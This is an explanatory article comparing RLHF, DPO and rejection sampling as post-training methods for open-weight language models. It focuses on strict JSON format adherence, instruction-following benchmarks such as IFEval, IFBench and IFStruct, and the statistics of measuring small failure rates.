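# RLHF, DPO and rejection sampling compared: cost, and how well open-weight models keep to a required output format

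## The three pipelines and the formats they are asked to produce

A developer first trains a large language model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards is called post-training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and rejection sampling are three common post-training methods, which differ in complexity and cost. Anyone who builds on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download, run and train further) may have to choose among them.

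A program that calls a language model usually needs the answer in an exact format, often JSON, a plain-text notation for data made of named fields and lists. People also set format requirements, such as three bullet points or a reply under a hundred words. The lighter pipelines might leave open-weight models worse at meeting these requirements.

### One request, four failures

Take this request:

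> Suggest two recipes that use chickpeas. Reply with one JSON object and nothing else. The object has a single key, `recipes`, holding a list of exactly two recipes. Each recipe has exactly three fields: `name` (text), `minutes` (a whole number from 5 to 60) and `ingredients` (a list of text items).

A correct output looks like this:

```json
{"recipes": [
  {"name": "Chickpea curry", "minutes": 35,
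   "ingredients": ["chickpeas", "coconut milk", "spinach"]},
  {"name": "Hummus", "minutes": 10,
   "ingredients": ["chickpeas", "tahini", "lemon"]}
]}
```

And here are four ways to get it wrong, each of which a human reader would probably forgive:

| Failure | Fragment of the output | Is the whole output still valid JSON? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra prose | `Sure! Here are two ideas: {"recipes": [` | No |
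| Broken syntax | `["chickpeas", "tahini", "lemon",]` | No, because of the last comma |
| Invented field | `"minutes": 10, "difficulty": "easy"` | Yes |
| Number given as a string | `"minutes": "10"` | Yes |

Extra prose and broken syntax are easy to notice because the program that reads the JSON stops with an error. An invented field or a number in quotes can get through without an error and cause problems later. For example, adding five minutes to `"10"` in JavaScript gives `"105"` instead of `15`.

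Catching all four requires a checker, a program that tests whether an output meets a stated requirement. For the recipe request, the checker parses the whole output as JSON and compares it with a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields, types and ranges. Under strict format adherence, an output counts as correct only if a program finds that it meets every stated requirement of form. The standard covers only form, so a correctly formatted recipe passes even if the curry would taste bad.

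Small failure rates matter because calls come in chains. Suppose a model gets the format right 98% of the time, and a task needs twenty calls in a row. All twenty succeed with probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. By the thirty-fifth call the odds of a clean run have dropped below even. At 99.9% per call, twenty calls succeed together 98% of the time, so the last two percentage points are worth a good deal more than they look. (The sum treats failures as independent. If they cluster on particular requests, more runs come through clean, but trying again on a bad request helps less.)

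Developers can also prevent many of these failures without training the model. During generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given grammar or schema. It works well for JSON but poorly for limits such as "under a hundred words". It also hides what the model would have written unaided, which is what training changes.

### From base model to assistant

The RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a line that resembles a search query. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

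Given the chickpea request, a base model might well produce two recipes in JSON, but it might equally continue the request with a fourth field, a second exercise and a forum reply. It can write JSON because its training text contained plenty of it, but it does not reliably treat the text as a request, answer it once and stop.

Most of that tendency comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. It uses the same next-token objective as before, but on data made up entirely of requests and good replies. The RLHF Book describes SFT as the stage that teaches formatting and provides the basis for following instructions. After SFT on enough requests for JSON paired with JSON replies, a model will usually reply in JSON when asked.

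Training continues after SFT because SFT usually, but not always, gets the model to keep to the format. SFT works token by token, so the quotation mark that turns `10` into `"10"` is one token among a hundred or more and gets no special weight. Ordinary SFT data also contains no answers marked as wrong. Later stages can judge the answer as a whole and push the model away from bad ones. The RLHF Book credits RLHF with generalising far better across domains than SFT, partly for those reasons.

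### Three ways to go further

All three methods start from the model being trained. The literature calls this model the policy because it assigns probabilities to outputs, and training shifts those probabilities.

RLHF starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and marking one as chosen and the other as rejected. The developer trains a reward model on these preference pairs to score any answer. The policy, which is the model being trained, then repeatedly generates answers to batches of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The two algorithms that recur in this literature are PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and GRPO, which instead compares a group of answers sampled for the same prompt. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the policy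 can drift towards bad answers that score well. Developers commonly limit this by keeping the policy close to a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.

DPO uses the same preference pairs but needs no separate reward model and no sampling loop. It trains the policy directly to widen the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, measured against the reference model. In its simplest form, it is a pass over a fixed file of pairs, which the developer may have collected months ago or downloaded. For the recipe request, a useful pair would have the correct object as the chosen answer and the same object with `10` written as the string `"10"` as the rejected one.

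Rejection sampling is the simplest of the three. The developer samples several answers per prompt, keeps the best or those that pass a check, and fine-tunes the model on them with ordinary SFT. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes typically sampling between 10 and 30 answers per prompt from the latest model and using a reward model to choose the best. In later rounds, Meta also added system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) to steer the answers towards the desired tone, style or formatting. The model never trains on the rejected answers, so it learns nothing directly from them.

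### Where the reward comes from

The RLHF loop can also run with a program in place of the reward model. In this checker-based RL, the policy writes an answer, the checker returns pass or fail, and the algorithm updates the policy based on that result. The literature calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because it shares its loop and often its algorithm with RLHF, people treat the two as one method called "RL", which is a serious mistake when the question is about format.

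Suppose annotators compare two replies to the chickpea request and tend to prefer the one that opens with a friendly sentence. A reward model trained on their choices will score replies with friendly sentences higher, while a checker gives the same reply zero. More RLHF could then lower strict format adherence while more checker-based RL raised it, even if both used the same algorithm. Whether reinforcement learning helps with format therefore depends on the reward.

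The source of the reward is also independent of the training method. A checker can select the passing answers for rejection sampling, or label pairs for DPO, with a passing answer as chosen and a failing one as rejected. A result reported for DPO may therefore reflect the human preferences used as labels, and may not carry over to DPO on pairs that a checker has labelled.

In practice, the distinction between a checker and a reward model is somewhat blurred. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, notes that modern reinforcement learning relies heavily on language models as graders where no program can verify the answer. Such a grader can read a format requirement, so it is closer to a checker than a reward model trained on preferences is, but it can also misread the requirement.

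### Stages of one recipe

Developers often chain these methods, so treating them as rivals is mostly wrong. Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data it had so far, used it to select responses by rejection sampling, fine-tuned on those responses together with other data, and then ran DPO on the most recent preference pairs. This recipe uses no reinforcement learning, but it still requires a reward model and a great deal of sampling.

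The Allen Institute for AI trained the "Think" variant of its fully open Olmo 3 models, which reasons at length before answering, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains at each stage. It also reports that the DPO stage prepares the model for effective reinforcement learning, so comparing DPO and RL as alternatives would miss part of what DPO contributed. The institute also released RL-Zero, a family of models trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. Precise instruction following is one of the family's four training domains.

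By late 2026 the leading open-weight releases rely much more on reinforcement learning. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the clearest case. When it launched in October, Willison (2026) observed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so highly against frontier models before. The weights came out only in November. In its blog post announcing the model, Moonshot describes it as a version of Kimi K3 post-trained with substantially more compute, most visibly for joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

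The underlying recipe dates from July. The abstract of Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), presents reinforcement learning as central to training, across general, agentic and coding work and several levels of reasoning effort. Study notes on the full report by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, list the stages as SFT, then nine specialist models trained by reinforcement learning, then multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In the last stage, a single student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities its teachers assign to them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes much the same structure, with SFT and GRPO for each specialist and distillation in place of an earlier mixed reinforcement-learning stage.

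Even the order of stages varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a small SFT stage, then reinforcement learning, then a new round of SFT on rejection-sampled answers, and then reinforcement learning again. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the open Apertus 1.5 models had reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of Olmo 3's order.

| Model | Post-training stages, in order | Described in |
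|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of: reward model, rejection sampling, SFT, DPO | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT, RL, SFT on rejection-sampled answers, RL | *What Broke & Why* |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | SFT, DPO, RL | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero (2025) | RL only | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | SFT, RL, DPO, a further alignment stage | *Apertus 1.5* |
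| Kimi K3 (2026) | SFT, nine RL specialists, distillation into one model | Diogenes / Oratis |

These models also differ in size, base training and data, so differences in their format scores cannot be attributed to the algorithm. Comparing checkpoints within one pipeline is much cleaner. *Apertus 1.5* scores the model after each stage, so the difference between consecutive scores shows what each stage added. That measurement holds only for the stage's position in the pipeline, because a late stage may have few format errors left to fix.

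### What "lighter" can mean

The claim to test is that lighter pipelines leave open-weight models worse at strict format adherence. The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, from the 2023 paper *LIMA*, offers a decent argument against it even before any measurement. It holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that alignment mostly teaches it which formats to use. If so, a few thousand good examples should be enough to teach a format. The RLHF Book rejects the hypothesis as an account of post-training in general, because reinforcement learning now produces large gains in reasoning, but accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. The hypothesis may be closest to right about format. But a model that has learned to reply in JSON may still sometimes put a number in quotation marks, and the twenty-call arithmetic depends on whether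 it avoids such errors every time.

The word "lighter" needs pinning down as well, because it has at least three meanings, and they come apart.

A lighter pipeline can mean one with fewer stages. In that sense, the claim is true only where the missing stage was the one that taught format. RL-Zero is extremely light by this measure because it has one stage, though that stage can require a lot of computation.

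"Light" can mean having no reward model. Checker-based RL is light in this sense, though heavy in most others. For the chickpea request, the lack of a reward model should matter little because a checker can judge the output, and dropping a reward model that rewards friendly openings might even help.

It can also mean that training uses no fresh samples. On-policy data are training outputs sampled from the current policy rather than from an older or different model. RLHF and checker-based RL produce such data continually, rejection sampling produces it once per round, and DPO on a downloaded file never does. In this sense, the claim has a plausible mechanism. If the policy usually errs by putting numbers in quotes, but the pairs in the file came from a model that usually erred by adding a chatty opening, DPO will mainly train against an error the policy seldom makes and do little to correct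 its usual one.

Meta called the Llama 3 procedure relatively simple next to reinforcement-learning algorithms, which it found tend to be less stable and harder to scale. The procedure was still demanding, with six rounds that each required a reward model and new samples. For DPO, the team mainly used the latest preference pairs, collected with the best models from previous rounds, to keep the data close to what the current policy generates. If Llama 3 keeps to a required format well, that is evidence against the need for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show whether a developer could have skipped the sampling.

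## Measuring whether a model keeps to a format

Before choosing a pipeline, a developer needs to know how often the starting model already breaks the format and how often the application can tolerate a break. Finding this out takes little work compared with a training run. If the model already breaks the format less often than the application can tolerate, the developer doesn't need to train it to keep to the format.

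### Setting a target

The required success rate depends on how the output will be used. For all twenty calls in a chain to keep to the format 95% of the time, each call has to succeed with probability 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.74%. Someone who reads every answer and asks again when one looks wrong might be happy with 90%.

The developer then writes the checker and runs the starting model on prompts like those it will receive in use, with the same prompt template, sampling settings and reasoning mode. Sorting the failures by type helps, because a model that adds chatty openings needs different training data from one that puts numbers in quotation marks. The test prompts must stay out of the training data so that the developer can repeat the test after training.

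Confirming a low failure rate takes many prompts. A model that fails on 1% of calls has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 prompts without an error (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A perfect score on 300 prompts is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but the twenty-call task requires a rate of 0.26% or lower. Equally strong evidence for that rate would require nearly 1,200 prompts without an error.

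Public benchmarks can't replace this test, because their prompts come from other applications. They help in picking a starting model, and most published comparisons of pipelines rely on them.

### IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, chose 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a number of bullet points or a ban on commas. They built 541 prompts, each containing one or more of these instructions. They used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, then edited the prompts by hand.

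In one prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the answer under the keys Name, Location and Year, in fewer than 487 words. Only the word limit counts towards the score, so a reply of "No idea" would pass.

Only one of the 25 instructions mentions JSON, and it asks for the entire output to be in JSON. It names no fields or types, so this kind of check catches only the two chickpea failures where the output isn't valid JSON.

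IFEval produces four scores, which can differ by several points. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that the model followed, while prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where it followed all of them. One item in *IFEval*, UK Government BEIS's guide to running the test, has three checks: no commas, at least three highlighted sections, and a word count. A reply that fails only the comma check scores two thirds at instruction level and zero at prompt level.

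Each of those two scores has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the reply as it stands. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the reply, covering every combination of deleting the first line, deleting the last line and removing bold or italic asterisks, and accepts the reply if any version passes. Zhou and colleagues added it because a model might end with exactly the required sentence but put it in bold. However, loose scoring also accepts a JSON object with "Sure, here it is:" on the line above, which would cause a parser to fail. Prompt-level strict accuracy is therefore the score to use when a program reads the output. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on it in late 2023, and 79.3% on the loose version.

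### IFBench

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues wrote 58 constraints that are not in IFEval. They attached most of them to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had people check that each pairing made sense. The resulting test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and uses the same strict and loose scoring as IFEval.

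Some IFBench items require formats that a program might well need. One asks for student grades in CSV, a plain-text format for tables, with five named columns, three rows, tabs between the columns and double quotes around every field. Another asks for the start dates of Napoleon's battles in the form YYYY-MM-DD. IFBench also has constraints that a program is probably less likely to need, such as a reply made only of words with a prime number of letters, or one containing ten palindromes.

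The overall score therefore mixes formatting with other constraints, such as those on words. After its DPO stage, Tülu 3 8B scored 25.5% overall, 35.2% on format and 7.0% on word constraints. Where category scores exist, the format score is a better measure of how well a model keeps to a format than the overall score.

### IFStruct and its relatives

*IFStruct*, published in June 2026 by Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, is the closest public match to the chickpea request. Each of its 2,000 prompts requires a few made-up items in JSON or in YAML, a notation that marks structure by indentation. A reply passes only if it meets every structural requirement: the exact fields with no extras, their types, the allowed values and ranges, the number of items, and any rule about commentary or code fences (the marks that set off a block of code).

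In the sample item, the user wants three poetry anthologies, each with a title, an editor and a list of three or four poems. Each poem has a title, a poet, a text and a line count from 2 to 40. The whole list must sit inside an object under the key `poetry_anthology`, with no code fence. The poems must keep their line breaks and include quotation marks, which is where weaker models tend to come unstuck. JSON allows neither character to appear raw inside a text field, so the model has to write each one in escaped form:

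```json
"poem_text": "The ferryman called, \"Last boat!\"\n  and nobody came."
```

Liquid AI varies how the prompt presents the schema, independently of what the schema contains. There are six styles:

- a request in ordinary chat prose
- a bullet list with explicit paths such as `poems[].poem_text`
- a raw JSON Schema
- an annotated example of the structure
- a flat glossary of paths
- a table drawn in plain text

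A language model rewrote half of the prompts as natural chat messages. In some of these, the user thinks out loud and changes their mind several times before settling on the final requirements.

If the prompt does not mention code fences, IFStruct's validator accepts output with or without one. This is lenient, because a program that passes the whole reply to a JSON parser would fail on the fence.

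TIGER AI Lab's *StructEval* tests 44 types of task across 18 formats, including text formats such as JSON and formats that a program renders as an image or page, such as SVG and HTML. It gives partial credit, some of it for content rather than format. JSONSchemaBench contains about 10,000 real-world schemas. As Liquid AI notes, its main use is to compare constrained-decoding engines, though it can also score a model's unaided output.

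### Where open-weight models stand

The table gives Liquid AI's scores in per cent. Most date from June 2026, but the rows for LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-9B come from Liquid AI's August announcement, *LFM2.5-2.6B*. In most model names, the number before B or M is the parameter count in billions or millions.

| Model | IFStruct | StructEval, text formats |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B-it | 95.90 | 80.21 |
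| gpt-oss-20b | 91.95 | 79.19 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 86.80 | 76.90 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 85.49 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.75 | 78.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.50 | – |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 76.65 | 75.64 |
| granite-4.1-8b | 68.45 | 74.69 |
| gemma-4-E2B-it | 64.85 | 76.18 |
| granite-4.0-h-tiny | 38.75 | 67.87 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.25 | 72.75 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 33.15 | 69.18 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 21.10 | 43.80 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.50 | 49.45 |
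| granite-4.0-h-350m | 1.70 | 26.34 |
| gemma-3-270m-it | 0.50 | 31.28 |

Liquid AI set the difficulty so that frontier models score close to 100%. The table leaves out very large open-weight models, such as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, which would probably score near the top. Even 95.9% is far below the 99.74% of the twenty-call task. However, IFStruct's prompts are deliberately awkward, and a developer's own may be easier.

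Partial credit hides much of the difference between models. Gemma-4-31B-it beats gemma-4-E2B-it by 31 points on IFStruct but by only 4 on StructEval, which gives partial credit. Many outputs are nearly right, but a program that needs all the fields can't use them.

The score for Qwen3.5-4B looks suspicious because it is 42 points below that of the 9B model in the same family and only 3 above that of the 2B model. On the Hugging Face page for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B*, an outside user trying to reproduce the results reported scores of 86.00%, 61.50% and 16.00% for Qwen3.5-4B. The user kept the random seeds the same and changed only the settings for thinking and for separating the reasoning from the final answer.

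This is one user's post, but the scoring rules make it believable. According to the documentation for Liquid AI's *IFStruct*, the validator removes reasoning inside recognised tags, but any visible reasoning outside those tags makes an unfenced reply fail to parse. A model can therefore write correct JSON and still score zero because its reasoning appears before the JSON. IFBench scores also vary between testers. Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes Qwen3.5-4B, reports 59.2% for the model, while Liquid AI reports 48.4%.

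None of this is enough to rank the training pipelines. Within the Gemma 4 family, IFStruct scores range from 65% to 96%, so differences in model size could easily hide any effect of the training method. LFM2.5-2.6B beats larger models, but Liquid AI pre-trained it on about 34 trillion tokens, ran two stages of SFT, distilled into it specialist models trained with checker-based RL, and finished with more RL. Its lead could come from any of those steps, from the data, or from the company's familiarity with its own benchmark, whose generator also produces training data.

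### High on IFEval, lower on IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues argue that most models have overfitted to IFEval, learning its 25 kinds of instruction better than the general skill of following instructions exactly. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with as few as 2 billion parameters, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Developers had also been generating data to train models to follow instructions exactly. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the report on Nemotron-4 340B, whose developers combined synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

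More recent scores show the same pattern, with a smaller gap at the top. The LFM and Granite scores come from Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* and *Introducing LFM2.5*, the Kimi K2.5 scores from Alibaba Cloud, and the rest from two of Qwen's model pages.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 76.5 | 18.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 70.2 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.9 | 69.0 | 19.9 |
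| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 88.9 | 61.5 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 37.4 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 77.0 | 40.7 | 36.3 |
| Granite-4.0-h-1b | 80.1 | 24.9 | 55.2 |

A gap between the two tests does not prove overfitting, because IFBench is also harder. Avoiding commas, as in IFEval, is easier than alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, as in IFBench. The three models that all score 88.9% on IFEval are stronger evidence of overfitting, since their IFBench scores differ by up to 17.5 points, but IFEval may only have become too easy to separate them. Either way, IFEval is no longer much use for choosing between good models.

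A small experiment in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence. They took 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit and varied only the limit, in steps of ten from 50 to 800 words. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose and fell erratically as the limit changed, and a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make it fail many prompts. A higher limit is, if anything, easier to keep to, so a model with a general grasp of word limits should not fail more often after such a change.

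The same may be happening to IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard of independent test runs, ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Scores have clearly risen since 2025, but the 58 constraints have been public since then, so the scores don't show how much of the gain comes from better general skill and how much from practice on the test.

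A model's IFBench score also doesn't predict its IFStruct score. LFM2.5-350M and gemma-4-E4B-it score 40.7% and 39.2% on IFBench, but are more than 55 points apart on IFStruct. IFBench is therefore little help to a developer choosing a model for JSON output.

### How big a gap has to be

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of those it might have contained, so every score has some sampling error. For a pass rate *p* on *n* prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model passes 30% of IFBench's 300 prompts, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/300), or 2.6 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 35%.

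When two models both score around 30%, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either score, or 3.7 points. A gap of 2 or 3 points could therefore easily be due to chance. If only the published scores are available, the gap has to reach about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Someone with the individual results can compare the models more precisely, because both answered the same prompts and only the prompts where they disagree affect the difference in pass rates. Suppose one model passes 96 of the 300 prompts and the other passes 90, with 21 passed only by the first and 15 only by the second. They then disagree on 36 prompts, and the standard error of the difference is about (√36)/300, or 2 points. The gap is also 2 points, so it remains unconvincing.

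Sampling several answers per prompt reduces the standard error less than the total number of answers suggests. Liquid AI's *IFBench* leaderboard uses five attempts at each of the 300 prompts, or 1,500 in all. If every prompt were equally hard, this would cut the standard error of a 30% score from 2.6 points to 1.2. But if the model always passes some prompts and always fails the others, the standard error stays at 2.6. The true figure is between the two.

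Scores from larger tests have less random error. The standard error is 1.3 points for a score of 90% on IFEval's 541 prompts, and 0.9 points for a score of 80% on IFStruct's 2,000. Even on IFStruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are effectively tied, with scores 1.25 points apart. These standard errors cover only random sampling error, and the 70-point spread for Qwen3.5-4B came from differences in settings.

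### What a pass leaves out

None of the three main tests scores the content. In IFStruct's poetry item, a three-line poem with a `line_count` of 14 passes because 14 is a whole number between 2 and 40. Interfaze's *Introducing the Structured Output Benchmark (SOB)* gives a more serious example, an invented `invoice_total`. Because the value is a number, the next program accepts it and uses the wrong amount.

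Passing a prompt once is also weak evidence that a model would pass if the request were reworded. Dong and colleagues gave each IFEval prompt nine variants: three rephrasings, three with an extra requirement that the checker ignores, and three with a slightly different constraint or task. A model gets credit only if it passes the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 drops from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this measure, a relative fall of 18.3%, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-0.6B drops from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative fall of 61.8%. The ranking of models also changes. Gemma-3-IT-27B is 17th among 26 open-weight models on the original prompts and 7th on the stricter measure.

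Those falls sound worse than they are, because small failure rates add up over ten versions as they do over a chain of calls. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It does better because its failures cluster. Rewording alone also lowers the pass rate fairly little. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best open-weight model in the study, passes 92.1% of the original prompts. That drops to 88.9% when it must also pass the three rephrasings, and to 80.0% when it must pass the original and the three versions with an extra requirement. A developer's own test should probably include added requirements, since users often make them.

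IFStruct's validator leaves out several rules that real schemas contain. Liquid AI lists text patterns, date and email formats, length limits, lists that must not repeat an item, fields that depend on other fields, and duplicate keys. For example, a date written as `31/12/2026` passes as text even if the receiving program accepts only `2026-12-31`. The validator also doesn't deliberately test the traps in YAML, where many parsers read an unquoted `no`, such as the country code for Norway, as false. A developer whose schema uses any of these rules has to add them to the checker, which can only lower the pass rate on the same outputs or leave it unchanged.

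## Training on the best samples (rejection sampling)

A developer who has written a checker to measure format failures can also use it to choose training data, most directly through rejection sampling.

### One round, step by step

1. **Choose prompts.** The simplest choice is to reuse the SFT prompts, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that this can cause some overfitting. To improve format, the prompts need to contain format requirements.
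2. **Sample K answers to each prompt** from the current model. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, suggests 10 to 30 or more, at a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 0.7 to 1.0 so that the answers differ.
3. **Score every answer** with a reward model or a checker.
4. **Keep the best answers**, or the ones that pass.
5. **Fine-tune on them** with ordinary SFT.
6. **Repeat** with the new model, if another round seems worth the cost.

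Suppose the model answers the chickpea request 16 times. Eleven answers pass and five fail, three because they open with "Sure!" and two because they put the minutes in quotation marks. The developer trains on some or all of the eleven and discards the five that failed.

In step 4, the developer can keep the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the five highest scores overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, which can tilt the data towards easy prompts. Similarly, with a checker, the developer can keep one passing answer per prompt or all of them.

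### Selecting with a reward model

For Llama 3, Meta sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from either the best checkpoint of the previous round or the best one for a particular skill such as coding. The reward model picked the best answers, and Meta then went back to the pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on those answers, along with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data.

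In later rounds, Meta added system prompts, which changed the responses that the reward model scored. In a coding example in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the system prompt leads to a solution with comments, clearer variable names and lower memory use. For the chickpea request, a system prompt that forbids greetings and code fences would make passing answers more common. If the developer then leaves that system prompt out of the training examples, the model can learn to give passing answers without it.

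Meta also needed rules to supplement the reward model. Data from the early rounds contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, so the team wrote rules to remove or modify such examples. For non-English prompts, it checked that answers matched the prompt's language and script before using the reward model to choose among them.

A general reward model is poor at detecting a single broken requirement. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of GPT-4o answers in which one answer met every requirement and the other broke at least one. (Their test is also called IFBench, but it is unrelated to the benchmark of that name described earlier.) Six trained reward models preferred the better answer 72% to 87% of the time when the worse one broke three or more requirements, but only 54% to 60% of the time when it broke just one. Random choice would give 50%. Some of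 the requirements concerned content or style, so the test doesn't measure format alone.

If a reward model's scores are unrelated to format, it selects badly formatted answers about as often as the policy writes them. With an 80% pass rate among the samples, about 80% of the selected answers will pass, and fine-tuning on them will train the model to fail about as often as before. A slight preference for correct format helps only slightly. If the reward model picks the passing answer 57% of the time when it has one of each, choosing between two samples raises the pass rate in the training data from 80% to 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.57, or about 82%. A reward model that favours long, detailed or friendly answers could lower the pass rate below 80%.

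The obvious remedy is to run the checker first and use the reward model to choose among the answers that pass. Peng and colleagues instead added the checker's score to the reward model's. A language model wrote a Python check for each requirement, and the total also included a check on facts. Accuracy on the pairs with one broken requirement rose from 59.5% to 78.0%. Without the format and length checks, most of the gain across the whole test disappeared.

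### Selecting with a checker

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations*, used only a checker. They used GPT-4 to expand a set of 16 hand-written constraints to about 60, covering structures such as JSON and YAML, word counts, punctuation and number formats. Each constraint consists of a template with blanks, a list of values to fill them and a Python function that tests the output. They attached one, two or three constraints to questions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

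The model wrote up to four answers to each prompt, and the Python functions sorted them into passes and failures. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the passes, then ran DPO on pairs of a passing and a failing answer. They began with one constraint per prompt, then repeated the cycle with two and three, sampling again from the newly trained model each time. On 200 outputs, the Python functions judged every one correctly in half a second, while GPT-4o judged 70% correctly in 205 seconds.

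The table gives pass rates in per cent, before and after all three rounds.

| Model | One constraint | Two constraints | Three constraints | IFEval, prompt-level strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.2 → 61.9 | 22.8 → 32.7 | 9.5 → 16.0 | 40.9 → 37.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50.9 → 57.6 | 22.0 → 27.7 | 9.3 → 13.3 | 31.4 → 40.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 60.4 → 85.6 | 31.9 → 59.7 | 15.8 → 38.4 | 68.2 → 68.5 |

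All three models improved on the constraints they were trained on, and LLaMA-3-8B overtook GPT-4-turbo, which passed 35.3% of the prompts with three constraints. Only LLaMA-2-7B clearly improved on IFEval. On InfoBench, a test of general instruction following judged by GPT-4, Mistral-7B fell by 2 points and LLaMA-3-8B by 5.

Most of the first-round gain for LLaMA-3-8B came after the rejection-sampling step. Fine-tuning on the passing answers alone raised its score on single constraints from 59.75% to 61.22% but slightly lowered its scores on two and three constraints. DPO alone raised the single-constraint score to 63.26%, but fine-tuning followed by DPO raised it to 77.96%.

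The sampling counts may explain this. Of 9,865 single-constraint prompts, 7,775 produced a passing answer, 6,945 of them on the first try, so about 89% of the fine-tuning examples came from prompts the model could already handle. Only 830 prompts produced a failure followed by a pass. Judging by the counts, these supplied all 1,040 DPO pairs, each of which included a mistake the model had made.

The first-round comparison is clear, but the later rounds are harder to interpret. The models labelled "SFT only" score 76.58% on single constraints in round two and 79.86% in round three. If those models never had DPO, repeated rejection sampling got within six points of the full method. But if each started from the previous round's DPO model, the extra fine-tuning lowered the score both times.

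### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

If a model passes a prompt with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one passing answer in K independent samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^K. With 16 samples, this gives:

| Pass rate per sample | Chance of at least one pass in 16 | Average number of passes in 16 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 8 | 5 |
| 20% | 97% | 3.2 | 14 |
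| 5% | 56% | 0.8 | 59 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.16 | 299 |

If the developer keeps every passing answer, a prompt with a 50% pass rate contributes ten times as many examples as one with a 5% pass rate. Keeping only one passing answer per prompt reduces the ratio to less than two to one. But 44% of the prompts with a 5% pass rate still contribute nothing, even though the model most needs practice on them.

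Real prompts do vary this much in difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' single-constraint data, 70% of the prompts passed on the first try. If all the prompts had been equally hard, about 70% of the remainder would have passed on the second try, but 23% did. On the third try 5% passed, and on the fourth 2% passed.

The problem is worse when a request has several requirements. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled answers from five open-weight models to prompts with up to five constraints. The share of answers that met every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for Qwen 72B. Of the fully correct cases, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. If the prompts were spread evenly from one constraint to five, each extra constraint roughly halved the chance of success. Using several models had limited benefit because most of them passed the same easy prompts and failed the same hard ones.

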